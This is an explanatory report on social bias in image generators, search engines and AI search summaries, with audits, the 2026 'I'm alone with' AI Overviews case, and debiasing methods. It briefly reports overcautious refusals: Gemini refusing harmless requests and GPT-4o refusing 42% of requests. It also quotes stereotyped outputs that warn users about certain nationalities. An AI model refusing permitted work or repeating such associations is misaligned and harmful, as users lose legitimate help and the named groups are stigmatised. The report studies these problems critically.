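| Prompt | Women, GPT Image 1.5 | Women, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
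|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Overall, women made up 29.4% of the people GPT generated and 93.7% of those Gemini generated. An auditor who combined the two would get 61.5% and might think the problem was mild. Despite the models' opposite defaults, the order of the four prompts by share of women was the same for both. Both models may have learned to associate "someone" with women more than "a human being", and differ mainly in their baseline share of women, but four prompts are too few to be sure.

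The software classified about 96% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 97% of those in GPT's as White. It classified none of the 1,600 people in Gemini's pictures as Black, compared with 38 in GPT's. Skin colour varied more than these labels did. For "a person", 71% of Gemini's pictures fell into the third and fourth of six skin types on a scale that dermatologists use, compared with 6% of GPT's. Some of this difference may come from warm lighting and make-up, which were common in pictures of women and affect the measurement. The software may also have labelled some ambiguous faces as White.

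Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for male bias in its data, while GPT's images stayed closer to its web training data. The audit covered only finished pictures, so this explanation is a guess.

### The same worker in a different scene

An image generator that draws a nurse as a woman in scrubs might draw the nurse differently when the prompt describes an activity unrelated to nursing. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContextBias* with prompts for 92 occupations. They used three kinds of context: no scene ("a photo of a nurse"), a related scene such as a clinic, and an unrelated scene such as a supermarket. Some prompts also gave the person an activity. The researchers removed places and activities that might themselves suggest a stereotype.

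Each of the 92 occupations had 18 prompts. Four open models (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) each made ten pictures per prompt, for a total of 66,240 pictures. GPT-5-mini, a model that can read images, then recorded up to 30 features of each picture, including apparent gender, clothes, tools, lighting and framing. In a check of 1,200 pictures, its labels agreed with the consensus of three people 83% of the time.

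The researchers measured how concentrated each feature was on a few values:

concentration = 1 − H / log k, where H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of pictures with each value and k is the number of possible values. For a feature with two values, such as male and female, an even split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.53, and a set of pictures that all have the same value scores 1.

The result depends on whether one merges the occupations before calculating the score. Suppose a generator draws every baker in warm light and every chemist in cool light. When the prompt sets the scene in a park, it still draws every baker in warm light, but it also draws 30% of the chemists that way.

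| | No scene | In a park |
|---|---|---|
| Bakers in warm light | 100% | 100% |
| Chemists in warm light | 0% | 30% |
| Concentration, each occupation separately, then averaged | 1 | 0.56 |
| Concentration, both occupations merged | 0 | 0.07 |

The park has made chemists more varied, which lowers the average for separate occupations, but also more like bakers, which raises the merged score.

Similarly, in the real pictures, concentration rose from 0.452 without a scene to 0.499 in unrelated scenes when all occupations were merged, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when each occupation was measured separately.

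| Features | Merged: no scene, then unrelated scene | Separate: no scene, then unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.457, 0.499 | 0.757, 0.721 |
| Objects | 0.251, 0.309 | 0.694, 0.654 |
| Scene | 0.430, 0.524 | 0.642, 0.657 |
| Camera | 0.668, 0.665 | 0.805, 0.743 |

Unrelated scenes therefore made pictures of different occupations look more alike, without making the pictures of any one occupation more uniform. When the occupations were merged, the look of the scene changed most. The camera score hardly changed because framing became much more uniform (up 0.120) and depth of field much more varied (down 0.154), and these changes nearly cancelled out.

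Concentration can't show whether the same trait stayed dominant. If a generator switched from drawing only women to drawing only men, its concentration score would be 1 both times. Kolli and colleagues therefore tracked individual traits too, and many of them barely changed. The table shows how often six of them appeared across the three contexts.

| Occupation and gender | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image |
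|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer, female | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Flight attendant, female | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Housekeeper, female | 100% | 95% | 86% | 100% |
| Mechanic, male | 99% | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| Scientist, male | 83% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Web developer, male | 99% | 85% | 94% | 99% |

Three years after the earlier finding, newer models still drew almost all flight attendants as women, and that share never varied by more than 5 percentage points between contexts.

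The researchers also gave each trait a consistency score, which is its percentage divided by 1 plus the range in percentage points. This score can make small differences between models look very large. "Dancer" and "female" scored 100 in three models but 19.7 in FLUX.1, even though 98.3% of FLUX.1's dancers were women, because that share varied by 4 points (98.3 / (1 + 4) = 19.7). The models differed more on housekeepers and scientists. In FLUX.1, the gender balance of housekeepers and web developers also changed clearly from one context to another, so context does sometimes matter.

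Clothes and tools also mostly stayed. The share of welders shown with gloves varied by less than 3 percentage points in every model, and the share of bakers shown with aprons by less than 5. The share of doctors shown with coats varied more, by up to 12 points in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Without the coat, nobody could tell that a picture of a person in a supermarket showed a doctor, so the coat isn't necessarily a stereotype. Gender isn't needed to identify the job in this way, because viewers can recognise a nurse who isn't a woman.

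The study has two weaknesses. The published traits are a small selection from 96,310, chosen partly because they persisted, so they don't show how common persistence is. The researchers also report that 93.3% of the links between an occupation and a trait survived changes of wording, but the average trait appeared in only 1.2% of pictures, so a statistical test would miss most changes. Still, the gender results are so lopsided that neither weakness can explain them.

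### When the prompt names no job

In a study of prompts about everyday life, the scene made far more difference. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues wrote 3,217 prompts for *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025). The prompts began with "a person" or a similar phrase and covered activities, places, objects and jobs. Five open models made 200 pictures for each prompt. The researchers discarded pictures with no identifiable person or with both men and women, which left about 2.3 million.

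| Type of prompt | Mostly women | Mostly men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care (88% women), crafts (85%), baking (76%) | Football (2%), mowing (3%), gaming (9%) |
| Places | Schools (68%), childcare (60%) | Car-related places (7%), baseball grounds (7%) |
| Objects | Jewellery (77%), fruit (63%) | Metal objects (21%), musical instruments (27%) |
| Jobs | Nursing (96%), care work (86%) | Construction (1%), installation (about 0%) |

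Pictures of housework followed gender stereotypes, with women in 68% of laundry pictures and 15% of lawn-mowing pictures. Women appeared in 24% of pictures from prompts about money, such as worrying about it.

Prompts about jobs gave the most extreme results and prompts about objects the mildest, with most objects near 40% women. Most audits have used only job titles, which makes a generator look more stereotyped than it is for many other requests. These audits also miss stereotypes about who bakes or plays computer games.

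These results fit with *ContextBias* if a job title is a stronger clue to gender than a place. In the everyday prompts, "a person" carries little information about gender, so the place or activity determines which gender appears. Every prompt in *ContextBias* named an occupation, so the supermarket had little effect. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an easy test would be to put "a person" into the same scenes as the nurse and the mechanic.

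### Two people in one picture

Adding a second person to a prompt can bring back a stereotype that seemed to have gone from pictures of one person. Wan and Chang asked DALL-E 3, OpenAI's generator at the time, for pictures of workers in 20 stereotypically male and 20 stereotypically female occupations. They first asked for one worker at a time, then for every possible pair, such as a CEO on the left and an assistant on the right. People labelled the gender of each figure.

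The researchers' score is the percentage of figures that match the stereotype minus the percentage that don't. It was 10 for single workers and 47 for pairs, which means 55% of single workers matched the stereotype, compared with 73.5% of workers in pairs.

| Occupations | Women when alone | Women when paired |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 65% | 25% |
| Stereotypically female | 75% | 72.5% |

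When DALL-E 3 drew one person, it drew a woman about 70% of the time, with only a modest difference between the two groups of jobs. Its overall score was low because it added women in both groups. When it drew pairs, it divided the jobs by gender, but women made up about half of all figures, so a simple count would wrongly suggest that the generator had become fairer.

Contrasting two jobs in a prompt may bring out the stereotype, because gender is one way to make two figures look different. OpenAI may also have mainly corrected pictures of one person. The single-person results are based on only three pictures per occupation, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a change of 40 points is too large to be explained by the small sample.

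### Adding a few words

The pairs came from a list, as the prompts in most audits do. Plitsis and colleagues instead had software look for revealing prompts. A language model builds a prompt one word at a time, under instructions not to mention gender or race. At each step, the software keeps the versions with the highest value of

log P(prompt) + λ log(average probability that the pictures show the chosen trait)

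The first term favours natural sentences, and the second favours skewed images, such as ones with more men. The number λ sets the balance between them. Small classifiers estimate the second term from the generator's internal values.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of images showing men from 65% to 95%. For artists, adding "focusing intently" raised it from 58% to 79%, while "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. Ordinary prompts for engineers produced 73% men, but a search found some prompts that raised this to 84% and others that produced 68% women.

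The search also found bias in two versions of the model that other researchers had corrected. One of them drew men 49% of the time on a standard set of occupation prompts, but 76% of the time on prompts that the search had found.

*ContextBias* may have found more stable results than the search because the two studies added different kinds of words. Kolli and colleagues added places and activities that they had checked for stereotypes. The search added moods, looks and clothes, including an engineer in a red dress with a pearl, which strongly implies a woman. One published example even describes a doctor's commitment to "her" patient. The researchers removed prompts that revealed the gender before they calculated the overall results, but prompts that only implied it, such as the one with the red dress, might have remained. The finding about "intense focus" is harder to dismiss, since the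 phrase could describe a scientist of any gender.

### From a photograph to a comic

The format requested for a picture can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) used prompts about two people that didn't say which one had some trait or problem. One prompt described a truck driver and an optometrist, one of whom failed to help. They requested each scene as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, then judged whether the result followed the stereotype, contradicted it or did neither.

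In four commercial models, 25.9% of photographs followed the stereotype. The figure was 9.6 points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. The table gives the results for English prompts in two of the models, with the middle column calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and format | Follows stereotype | Contradicts it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, photo | 17.7% | 14.5% | 67.7% |
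| GPT-Image-2, storyboard | 29.0% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-Image-2, comic | 40.3% | 43.3% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, photo | 17.4% | 10.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, storyboard | 34.8% | 23.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, comic | 44.9% | 36.2% | 18.8% |

The comics also contradicted stereotypes more often. A photograph of two people can leave open who failed to help, but a comic with a plot usually can't. Among the pictures that settled such a question, the share that followed the stereotype was lower for comics than for photographs in both models. The comic format mostly made the models settle questions that photographs had left open. Readers would still see more stereotypes in the comics, because more of the comics settled the question.

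Comics also added their own stereotypes when they showed why someone failed to help. The truck driver appeared confused or incompetent, while the optometrist had a busy schedule. Other symbols, such as colourful clothes and light bulbs for a creative person, appeared in every format.

Two open models gave a neutral result 93.6% of the time, but they had mostly failed to draw what the prompt described, so the figure is not evidence of fairness.

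### The same prompt in other languages

Korean prompts in that study produced stereotyped pictures 7.2 points more often than English ones. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of language, with five models, nine languages, 3,630 prompts and more than 1.8 million pictures. Gender balance differed between languages even for the same request to the same model. In one case, using the German "Doktor" and the English "doctor" with the same starting noise produced pictures that were almost identical except for the person's gender.

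Grammar makes it difficult to compare prompts across languages. The English word "doctor" fits anyone, but the German "Doktor" is grammatically masculine and is used both for men and as a general term, while "Doktorin" means only a woman. A German prompt therefore contains a clue about gender that the English one lacks. To avoid this, the researchers also described jobs without naming them, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". This neutral wording did little to reduce the bias, and the pictures sometimes matched the request less well. Some stereotypes hardly depended on language. In sample pictures from two models, accountants were mostly White men in all five languages shown.

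### Which features change most easily

Together, the audits suggest that some features respond to the prompt much more readily than others.

| Feature | Tends to stay the same | Tends to change |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, lighting and background | When only the wording changes | When the place or activity changes |
| Clothes and tools | When the job has a recognisable outfit | When the prompt describes other clothes |
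| Apparent gender | When the prompt names a strongly gendered job | When it names no job, adds a second person, or describes looks or mood |
| Race and skin colour | Under most neutral wording | Less often, and by smaller amounts |

Changing the prompt seems to shift race less than gender. All four prompts in the 2026 audit produced mostly White people, while the gender balance in GPT's images varied widely. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, about 10% of people were Black on the standard occupation prompts. When Plitsis and colleagues searched for prompts that would produce more Black people without mentioning race, the share reached only 27%. A similar search for women in the same model reached 66%. This is probably because English captions contain many words used mostly about women or men, but fewer used mostly about people who aren't White. Race in the generated images would then depend more on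 how many people of each race appear in the training pictures than on the words in the prompt.

This makes gender bias easier to miss than racial bias. An auditor who tries a few prompts will probably notice that almost everyone is White, but could easily choose prompts where the gender balance looks fine.

### A general fix in the wrong context

Developers can counter these defaults by making a generator vary the people it draws, but a prompt can imply a trait without stating it. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini found that it drew people of several races when they asked for German soldiers from 1943 or the founders of the United States. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range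 was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

The correction treated "a person walking a dog" and a German soldier in 1943 alike because neither prompt mentioned race. Varying race was reasonable for the dog walker, but the date and the army had already mostly determined the soldier's race.

Wan and Chang found that the same instruction can correct a stereotype too little in some prompts and too much in others. They added a sentence to their prompts saying that anyone could hold either job, whatever their gender. For the ten most stereotyped occupations, the share of figures that matched the stereotype fell from 96% to 63%. For pairs such as a manager and an assistant, it fell from 59% to 44%, so women were now more likely than men to be the manager.

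## Why do search engines show bias for some queries and not for others?

A search engine matches the words of a query to web pages, so one extra word can bring up different pages with a different mix of people. Engineers also tend to fix the queries that people complain about, so similar queries can keep the same bias. AI summaries can vary further because a language model writes them. In August 2026, when some users typed that they were alone with a person of a particular nationality, Google's summaries gave friendly advice for one nationality and emergency numbers for another. Learned stereotypes probably contributed, but it's unclear from the published evidence how much.

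### The search for "CEO"

In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with US labour statistics. Women were 11% of the people in pictures of CEOs but 27% of actual CEOs. For authors, the figures were 25% and 56%. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% of the people pictured but half of the workforce. In nearly half of the occupations, the results were within five percentage points of the workforce, so checking only engineers or pharmacists would have revealed little bias.

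Kay and colleagues also found in experiments that users rated results as better when they matched the stereotype of the job, and that skewed results slightly changed users' estimates of how many women worked in that job. If users also click on stereotyped pictures more often, a search engine that learns from clicks would rank those pictures higher.

The race shown in search results also varied with the query. In 2015 the graphic designer Johanna Burai searched Google for "hand" and found almost only white hands, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Breaking Bias*. One likely reason is that people seldom label white hands as white.

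By the time Feng and Shah (2022) wrote *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Google's results for "CEO" included more women. When they added a country to the query, as in "CEO United States", the old imbalance returned. They found the same weakness with other occupations and in three other search engines, Baidu, Naver and Yandex.

Feng and Shah could see only the search results, not what Google had changed. The obvious explanation is that Google fixed the query that attracted publicity but not similar ones. Correcting queries one at a time can't keep up with what people type. A list of 100 occupations, 200 countries and 10 adjectives makes 200,000 queries, and correcting the 100 job titles alone would fix one in 2,000 of them. Another possibility is that "CEO" mostly matches stock photographs, which publishers can choose to make more diverse, while "CEO United States" matches news photographs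 of the people who run large American companies, most of whom are men. The results for the longer query could then look more biased even if Google had applied the same correction to both.

Google has repaired AI summaries in a similarly narrow way. In January 2026 it withdrew summaries that gave misleading ranges for liver tests, but only for flagged search phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Summaries for other health searches stayed.

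### The same query in different countries

The word "person" does not specify a gender. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries, then repeated the study with 52 countries. The results contained a larger share of men in countries with more gender inequality. About 90% of the people pictured were men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland.

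Grammatical gender can't explain all of that contrast, because Hungarian, Turkish and Finnish all lack it. The study still shows only a correlation across countries, which differ in many other ways, including what their newspapers and companies publish online.

To find out whether such results affect people, the researchers ran experiments with 395 participants. They chose occupations that few people know, such as peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter), so that participants would have no firm idea of who did them. Before seeing any pictures, participants tended to imagine a man. Some then saw results that were 90% male, as in the most unequal countries, and still tended to imagine a man. Others saw an even mix and became more likely to imagine a woman. The pictures also influenced whom participants said they would hire. Search results probably have less effect on people's views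 of jobs they know better, such as nursing and engineering.

### Pictures, text and age

Bias also depends on whether a user searches for pictures or text. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly 3,495 kinds of people, such as "nurse" and "banker", were associated with women or men. They used more than a million images from Google, Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, and billions of words from the same kinds of source. The associations were stronger in images than in text, for both typically male and typically female kinds of people. Women were also scarcer in images than in text or in US census data.

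Gender bias in images and text is difficult to compare, because the researchers could count faces in a picture but had to estimate text's gender associations from word embeddings. An experiment supports the result more directly. More than 400 Americans looked up occupations on Google, and those who searched for images ended up with more gender-biased beliefs about the jobs than those who searched for text.

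Search results with equal numbers of women and men can still be biased in the ages they show. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men across occupations, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. The gap was widest for well-paid, high-status jobs, so it would be easier to notice in a search for "CEO" than in one for "cashier". In an experiment with 459 people, searching for images of occupations strengthened the same bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

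The researchers found a related pattern when they had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. It made the women about 1.6 years younger on average and gave them less experience. When it scored résumés, it gave older men the highest ratings. The hiring audits in which models favoured women would not have detected the gap in age and experience, because both applicants in each pair had the same age and work history, whereas here ChatGPT had to invent those details. Even a model that had passed such an audit could therefore show this bias if an employer asked it to draft a profile of the ideal candidate.

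### Friendly advice or an emergency number

In August 2026, people noticed that Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, responded very differently to "I'm alone with" depending on the nationality, ethnicity or religion that followed. *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026), published in the online magazine Futurism on 20 August, reported the first of the main tests, which followed up a Reddit post. In response to "I'm alone with an African", the AI summary advised locking the door and calling emergency services if the user felt unsafe, and a query about an Indian produced a similar warning. For a Briton, it suggested offering tea and mentioning the weather, according to a summary of the tests by Drecksler (2026) in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*.

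The same day, Google replied to complaints on the social network X. It agreed that the results were not what they should be and promised to improve them. It also said that results varied a lot between searches and that "these inconsistent warnings aren't unique to any one group", as Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* reports.

A video by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout made the case much better known in France. She typed that she was alone with an Italian, and then that she was alone with an Algerian. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, transcribed both answers for the technology site Next. Descriptions of the video often leave out that the answer about the Italian also mentioned safety, although it began with charm and gave no number to call. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, adds an exception that HuffPost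 found, a query about a Haitian.

| Person named | Google's answer, shortened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Briton | Offer tea and mention the weather | Drecksler |
| African | If you feel unsafe, lock the door and call emergency services | Tangermann and Christian |
| Italian | Enjoy the charm, but trust your intuition if you feel unsafe | Saliou |
| Algerian | If you feel in danger, call the police or text an emergency number | Saliou |
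| Israeli | An individual, just like anyone else | Islam Channel |
| Muslim | If you feel unsafe, leave or call 911 | Islam Channel |
| Haitian | Nationality makes no difference | Hajdari |

Sources give different dates for the French video. Saliou and Hajdari date it to 23 August, while Le Fil IA's *Gemini est-elle raciste… ou simplement moins hypocrite que nous ?* (2026), an article written by AI, puts it in mid-August, before Google's reply. Instagram encodes the creation time in each post's address, which for this video gives 22 August at about 11:23 UTC. The comedian may have uploaded it then and published it later, so 22 or 23 August is most likely. Google had already replied to the English-language complaints by either date, so it was not responding to the video.

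### What journalists found in other chatbots

Two French outlets tested more systems. In *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, published on 24 August, Imperatrice (2026) repeated the experiment for the site Numerama with several models and origins. She reported that AI systems such as Gemini could suddenly treat the user as in danger, depending on the nationality in the query.

Saliou published Next's tests of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude a day later. All three chatbots responded more favourably to the Western nationalities she tried than to several African ones, though to different degrees. They also presented "gitans", a French word for Roma people, as dangerous. Only Gemini reacted to the bare statement. According to Hajdari, ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers once the statement became a direct question.

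These tests show that the problem went beyond one product, but not how large it was. The same query can also produce different answers. In *Google’s AI Search is failing kids*, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reports that it asked AI Overviews the same history question repeatedly and got materially different answers 43% of the time. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, Mitra (2026), who researches search systems, reproduced the warning about a Muslim but got nothing similar for a Christian or a Hindu, while other users reported warnings for other religions. Mitra suggests that the results depended on place, time and user, and that Google may also pick at random among several likely answers.

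Random variation makes striking screenshots easy to find. Suppose Google showed a warning in 30% of searches, regardless of nationality. Someone who searched for ten nationalities once each would have a 97% chance of getting warnings for some and not for others, and would probably share the most offensive contrast. A tester would need about 100 searches for each nationality to distinguish a true warning rate of 60% from one of 40% with reasonable confidence.

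Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern. If nationality made no difference, the warnings should have appeared as often for Britons and Italians as for Africans and Algerians. Testers working separately, in English and French, mostly found a difference in the same direction.

### What changed afterwards

Google's answers soon became more neutral. By 26 August, HuffPost found that the same queries produced general replies or requests for more context, according to Hajdari. The summary about being alone with a Muslim now described it as normal and safe, and mentioned the controversy.

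After Futurism contacted Google, the nationality queries became neutral, but according to Drecksler, a query about someone from the US city of Virginia Beach still brought up the warning. On 28 August, Capoccia (2026) reported in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, an article for the Italian fact-checking site Facta, that some answers were still biased even though Google had said it had solved the problem.

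The contrast was still there in Russian in October. Life.ru's *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026) reports that a query about a Belarusian produced ideas for spending time together, while one about an Avar (a member of a North Caucasus people) produced advice to find a crowded place or seek help. The answer about Uzbeks had changed in late September from a warning to praise of their hospitality. Life.ru receives Russian state funding and published no systematic counts, so this is weak evidence. If it is right, the repair reached some languages and groups weeks before others, much as the improvement for "CEO" had not reached "CEO United States".

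### What the case can prove about training data

Many commentators blamed the web text Gemini was trained on. That is plausible, since language models do learn links between nationalities and danger. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) connected the case with the harmful associations that *StereoTales* had found in 23 models. But an AI summary also depends on the pages Google retrieves for the query, safety training, and Google's instructions to the model, any of which could produce a warning about an Algerian.

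Retrieved pages had clearly caused problems before. When an AI Overview recommended glue for keeping cheese on a pizza, the advice came from a discussion forum. Google's 2024 explanation of such errors, *AI Overviews*, also described "data voids", subjects on which the web has so little good material that a single joke page can determine the answer. Few serious pages discuss being alone with an Algerian, but frightening stories may match the words in the query.

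In July 2026, users complained that Google gave one answer when asked if it was acceptable to want only a white doctor and a different answer when asked the same about a Black doctor. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports Google's reply that the AI Overview seemed to be "picking up particular web pages" and that Gemini on its own did not give that response. In the August case, the standalone Gemini chatbot showed a similar bias, which makes particular pages a less convincing explanation. But the chatbot can also search the web, so the comparison doesn't rule them out. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, found that Google often shows an AI Overview when it can't match the query to specific pages, so an Overview doesn't always need a matching page.

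According to Drecksler, Google told Futurism that the word "alone" had set off a safety flag. Google has long tried to recognise people in danger from what they type. Its undated article *Comment L’IA protège notre moteur de recherche* describes showing helplines for searches about suicide, sexual assault, drug addiction and domestic violence, and using machine learning because people in a crisis phrase their searches in many ways. A search that starts with "I'm alone with" could well come from someone who is frightened.

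Researchers at Common Sense Media found that when a prompt clearly calls for a crisis referral, "Google catches it only some of the time", according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Google objected that the researchers had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries". A comedian's query about an Italian could also be called ambiguous and contrived. But a search engine can't distinguish a joke from a real emergency, so a woman who was afraid of an Italian man would have received a remark about his charm.

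The word "alone" appeared in every query, so it can't be the whole explanation, but it could have combined with a stereotype. Suppose a safety check gives each query a danger score and adds emergency numbers when the score is 50 or above. "Alone" adds 25 points, and learned associations make the score for an Algerian 4 points higher than for an Italian.

| Imaginary query | Danger score | Emergency numbers |
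|---|---|---|
| I'm with an Italian | 22 | No |
| I'm with an Algerian | 26 | No |
| I'm alone with an Italian | 47 | No |
| I'm alone with an Algerian | 51 | Yes |

In this example, "alone" would have set off the warning, as Google says, but a stereotype would have determined who got one, as its critics say. Even a weak association would have produced a large difference in the answers, so the contrast between tea and the police is poor evidence of how strong the association was. Google has not published how its check works.

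Product instructions may explain why Google gave advice at all. In *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, Mehta (2026) reported two months earlier that AI Overviews had started replying to ordinary phrases as if the user were talking to them. One user searched for "you mean a lot to me" and complained that the summary seemed to treat the phrase as flirting. A conventional search engine would have returned a list of links for "I'm alone with an Italian". Once a product treats that query as conversation, the model has to guess what the user wants, and a stereotype can influence the guess.

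The results from ChatGPT and Claude are the best published evidence for learned associations, because those systems use neither Google's models nor its instructions. However, their developers and Google all train on large amounts of web text and use similar kinds of safety training, so a pattern common to all three could come from the web text, the safety training, or both.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

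Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one part of the system at a time and repeating each query often enough to average out random variation.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned associations | Have the model complete the sentence before post-training, without search results or product instructions | It already predicts danger more often for the same groups |
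| Retrieved pages | Keep the query but swap the pages for Italians and Algerians | The warning moves with the pages |
| Safety training | Compare versions of the model from before and after it | The gap between groups appears or grows afterwards |
| Product instructions | Run the same model with and without them | The gap changes with the instructions |

However, turning off a component can give a misleading answer. In the imaginary example, removing the safety check would remove every warning, including the difference between Italians and Algerians, but that would not show that the check had invented the stereotype. Researchers would also have to find out whether the danger scores differed by nationality and trace what the check had learned from.

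Even clear evidence that learned associations cause the warnings would not show which text is responsible. To find out, researchers would need to compare the warnings with word counts from Gemini's training data and ideally retrain the model on altered text, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns. They would also need to examine the example answers used in post-training, which are also training data but may not come from the web.

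Only Google can run most of these tests on the system that gave the answers. Outsiders can vary the wording, for instance by replacing "alone with" with "having dinner with", and record which pages each summary cites. They can also run all the tests on an open model such as Olmo 3. That would show whether web text can produce this pattern, but not whether it did so in Gemini.

Repeating the searches now would reveal little about the original cause, because Google has changed its answers and the web has changed too. A search for "I'm alone with a Muslim" can now retrieve articles about the controversy, which is probably why Google's later summary mentioned it. Investigators would need Google's records of the pages, instructions and model version behind each answer to reconstruct what happened in August.

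## What reduces the bias, and at which stage?

Developers can reduce bias by changing the training data, the model or the product built on it. Each approach has worked on some measure of bias, but the improvement often doesn't show up on another measure, or disappears when someone trains the model further. The most dependable check is therefore to test the finished product on the task it will do, and to repeat the test whenever the model changes, though the law so far requires only parts of this.

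| Stage | Remedy | Benefit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Remove negative sentences about groups | "Supremacist" appeared near "white" at 19% of its former rate | Researchers did not train a model on the result |
| Data | Swap words such as "he" and "she" | Lower scores on three bias measures | Bias tended to rise in two of three tasks |
| Model | Post-training | Later models no longer favour White names in hiring | Many favour Black names instead |
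| Model | Edit internal values | Racial gaps in hiring mostly disappeared | An edit made before task training left surgeons' results unequal |
| Product | Tell the model to ignore gender or race | Almost no bias in simple hiring tests | No clear effect on Japanese résumés |
| Product | Remove names | Gender gap almost disappeared | GPT-4o refused 42% of requests |
| Product | Block requests | Gemini stopped drawing historical figures wrongly | Users lost all its pictures of people |
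| Product | Human review | A person can overrule the model | Biased recommendations swayed reviewers |

### Changing the data

Udagawa and colleagues, who labelled web sentences by their attitude towards social groups, also deleted negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about any group. Besides the change for "supremacist", the word "terrorist" appeared near "Arab" at 46% of its former rate, while "generosity" and "hospitality" became slightly more common. The method keeps sentences that mention a stereotype without endorsing it, such as "Not every white person is racist".

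If 20% of the sentences about a group are negative, reducing that share to 1% means deleting about 96% of the negative ones. Many of the deleted sentences would be accurate news reports, so a model might learn less about real racist violence. The links also remain in sentences that the classifier did not label as negative, which is probably why "terrorist" fell by only about half. Training a model from scratch on the filtered text would have cost too much, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

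Removing a whole source is simpler, but the effects are hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from Reddit. Without Reddit, gender scores were closer to 50% on both of their bias tests, but race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests.

Another method keeps the text but swaps words that refer to one group for words that refer to another, so "the doctor treated his patient" becomes "the doctor treated her patient". Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, gave seven language models extra training on news commentary with swapped words. They also tried two methods that changed the models instead of the text. All three methods lowered the models' scores on bias tests. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of one task. Bias tended to be higher than in untreated models when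 the task was to guess occupations from biographies or to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was lower when the task was to rate how similar two sentences are.

The models had relearned the bias from the task data. Masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by 1.7 to 1 in the biographies and by 2.5 to 1 in the data on whether one sentence follows from another. Labels can also teach a stereotype when the sentences are harmless. For example, if "A nurse is walking" is labeled as implying "A woman is walking", the model learns that nurses are women. The similarity task had only about 5,700 training examples, while each of the others had more than 250,000, which may be why the treatment's effect lasted longer there.

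### Changing the model

Post-training may have had the largest effect on decisions, if it caused the shift away from favouring White names in the hiring audits. But Gao and colleagues point out that a preference for Black names is no fairer than a preference for White ones. Post-training can also miss less obvious signals of race, such as dialect.

Developers can also edit the numbers inside a model. One method finds the direction in those numbers that best separates, for example, male words from female words, and then removes it. If h is the model's representation of a word and v is that direction (with length 1), the edited representation is

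h′ = h − γ(h · v)v

where γ sets the strength of the edit. At γ = 1, nothing remains of the word's position along that direction.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) applied a version of this edit to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They then fine-tuned the model to guess people's occupations from online biographies without pronouns. The edit lowered the model's score on a bias test, as intended, but after fine-tuning the model still recognised male surgeons about 1.3 times as often as female surgeons, however strong the edit was.

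Karvonen and Marks had more success with a similar edit, probably because they made it while the model was judging applicants, so no later training could undo it. In the surgeon experiment, fine-tuning came after the edit, and the model could learn about gender again from words such as "mother". An employer that rents a closed model such as GPT or Claude can't use either edit, because it has no access to the model's internal values.

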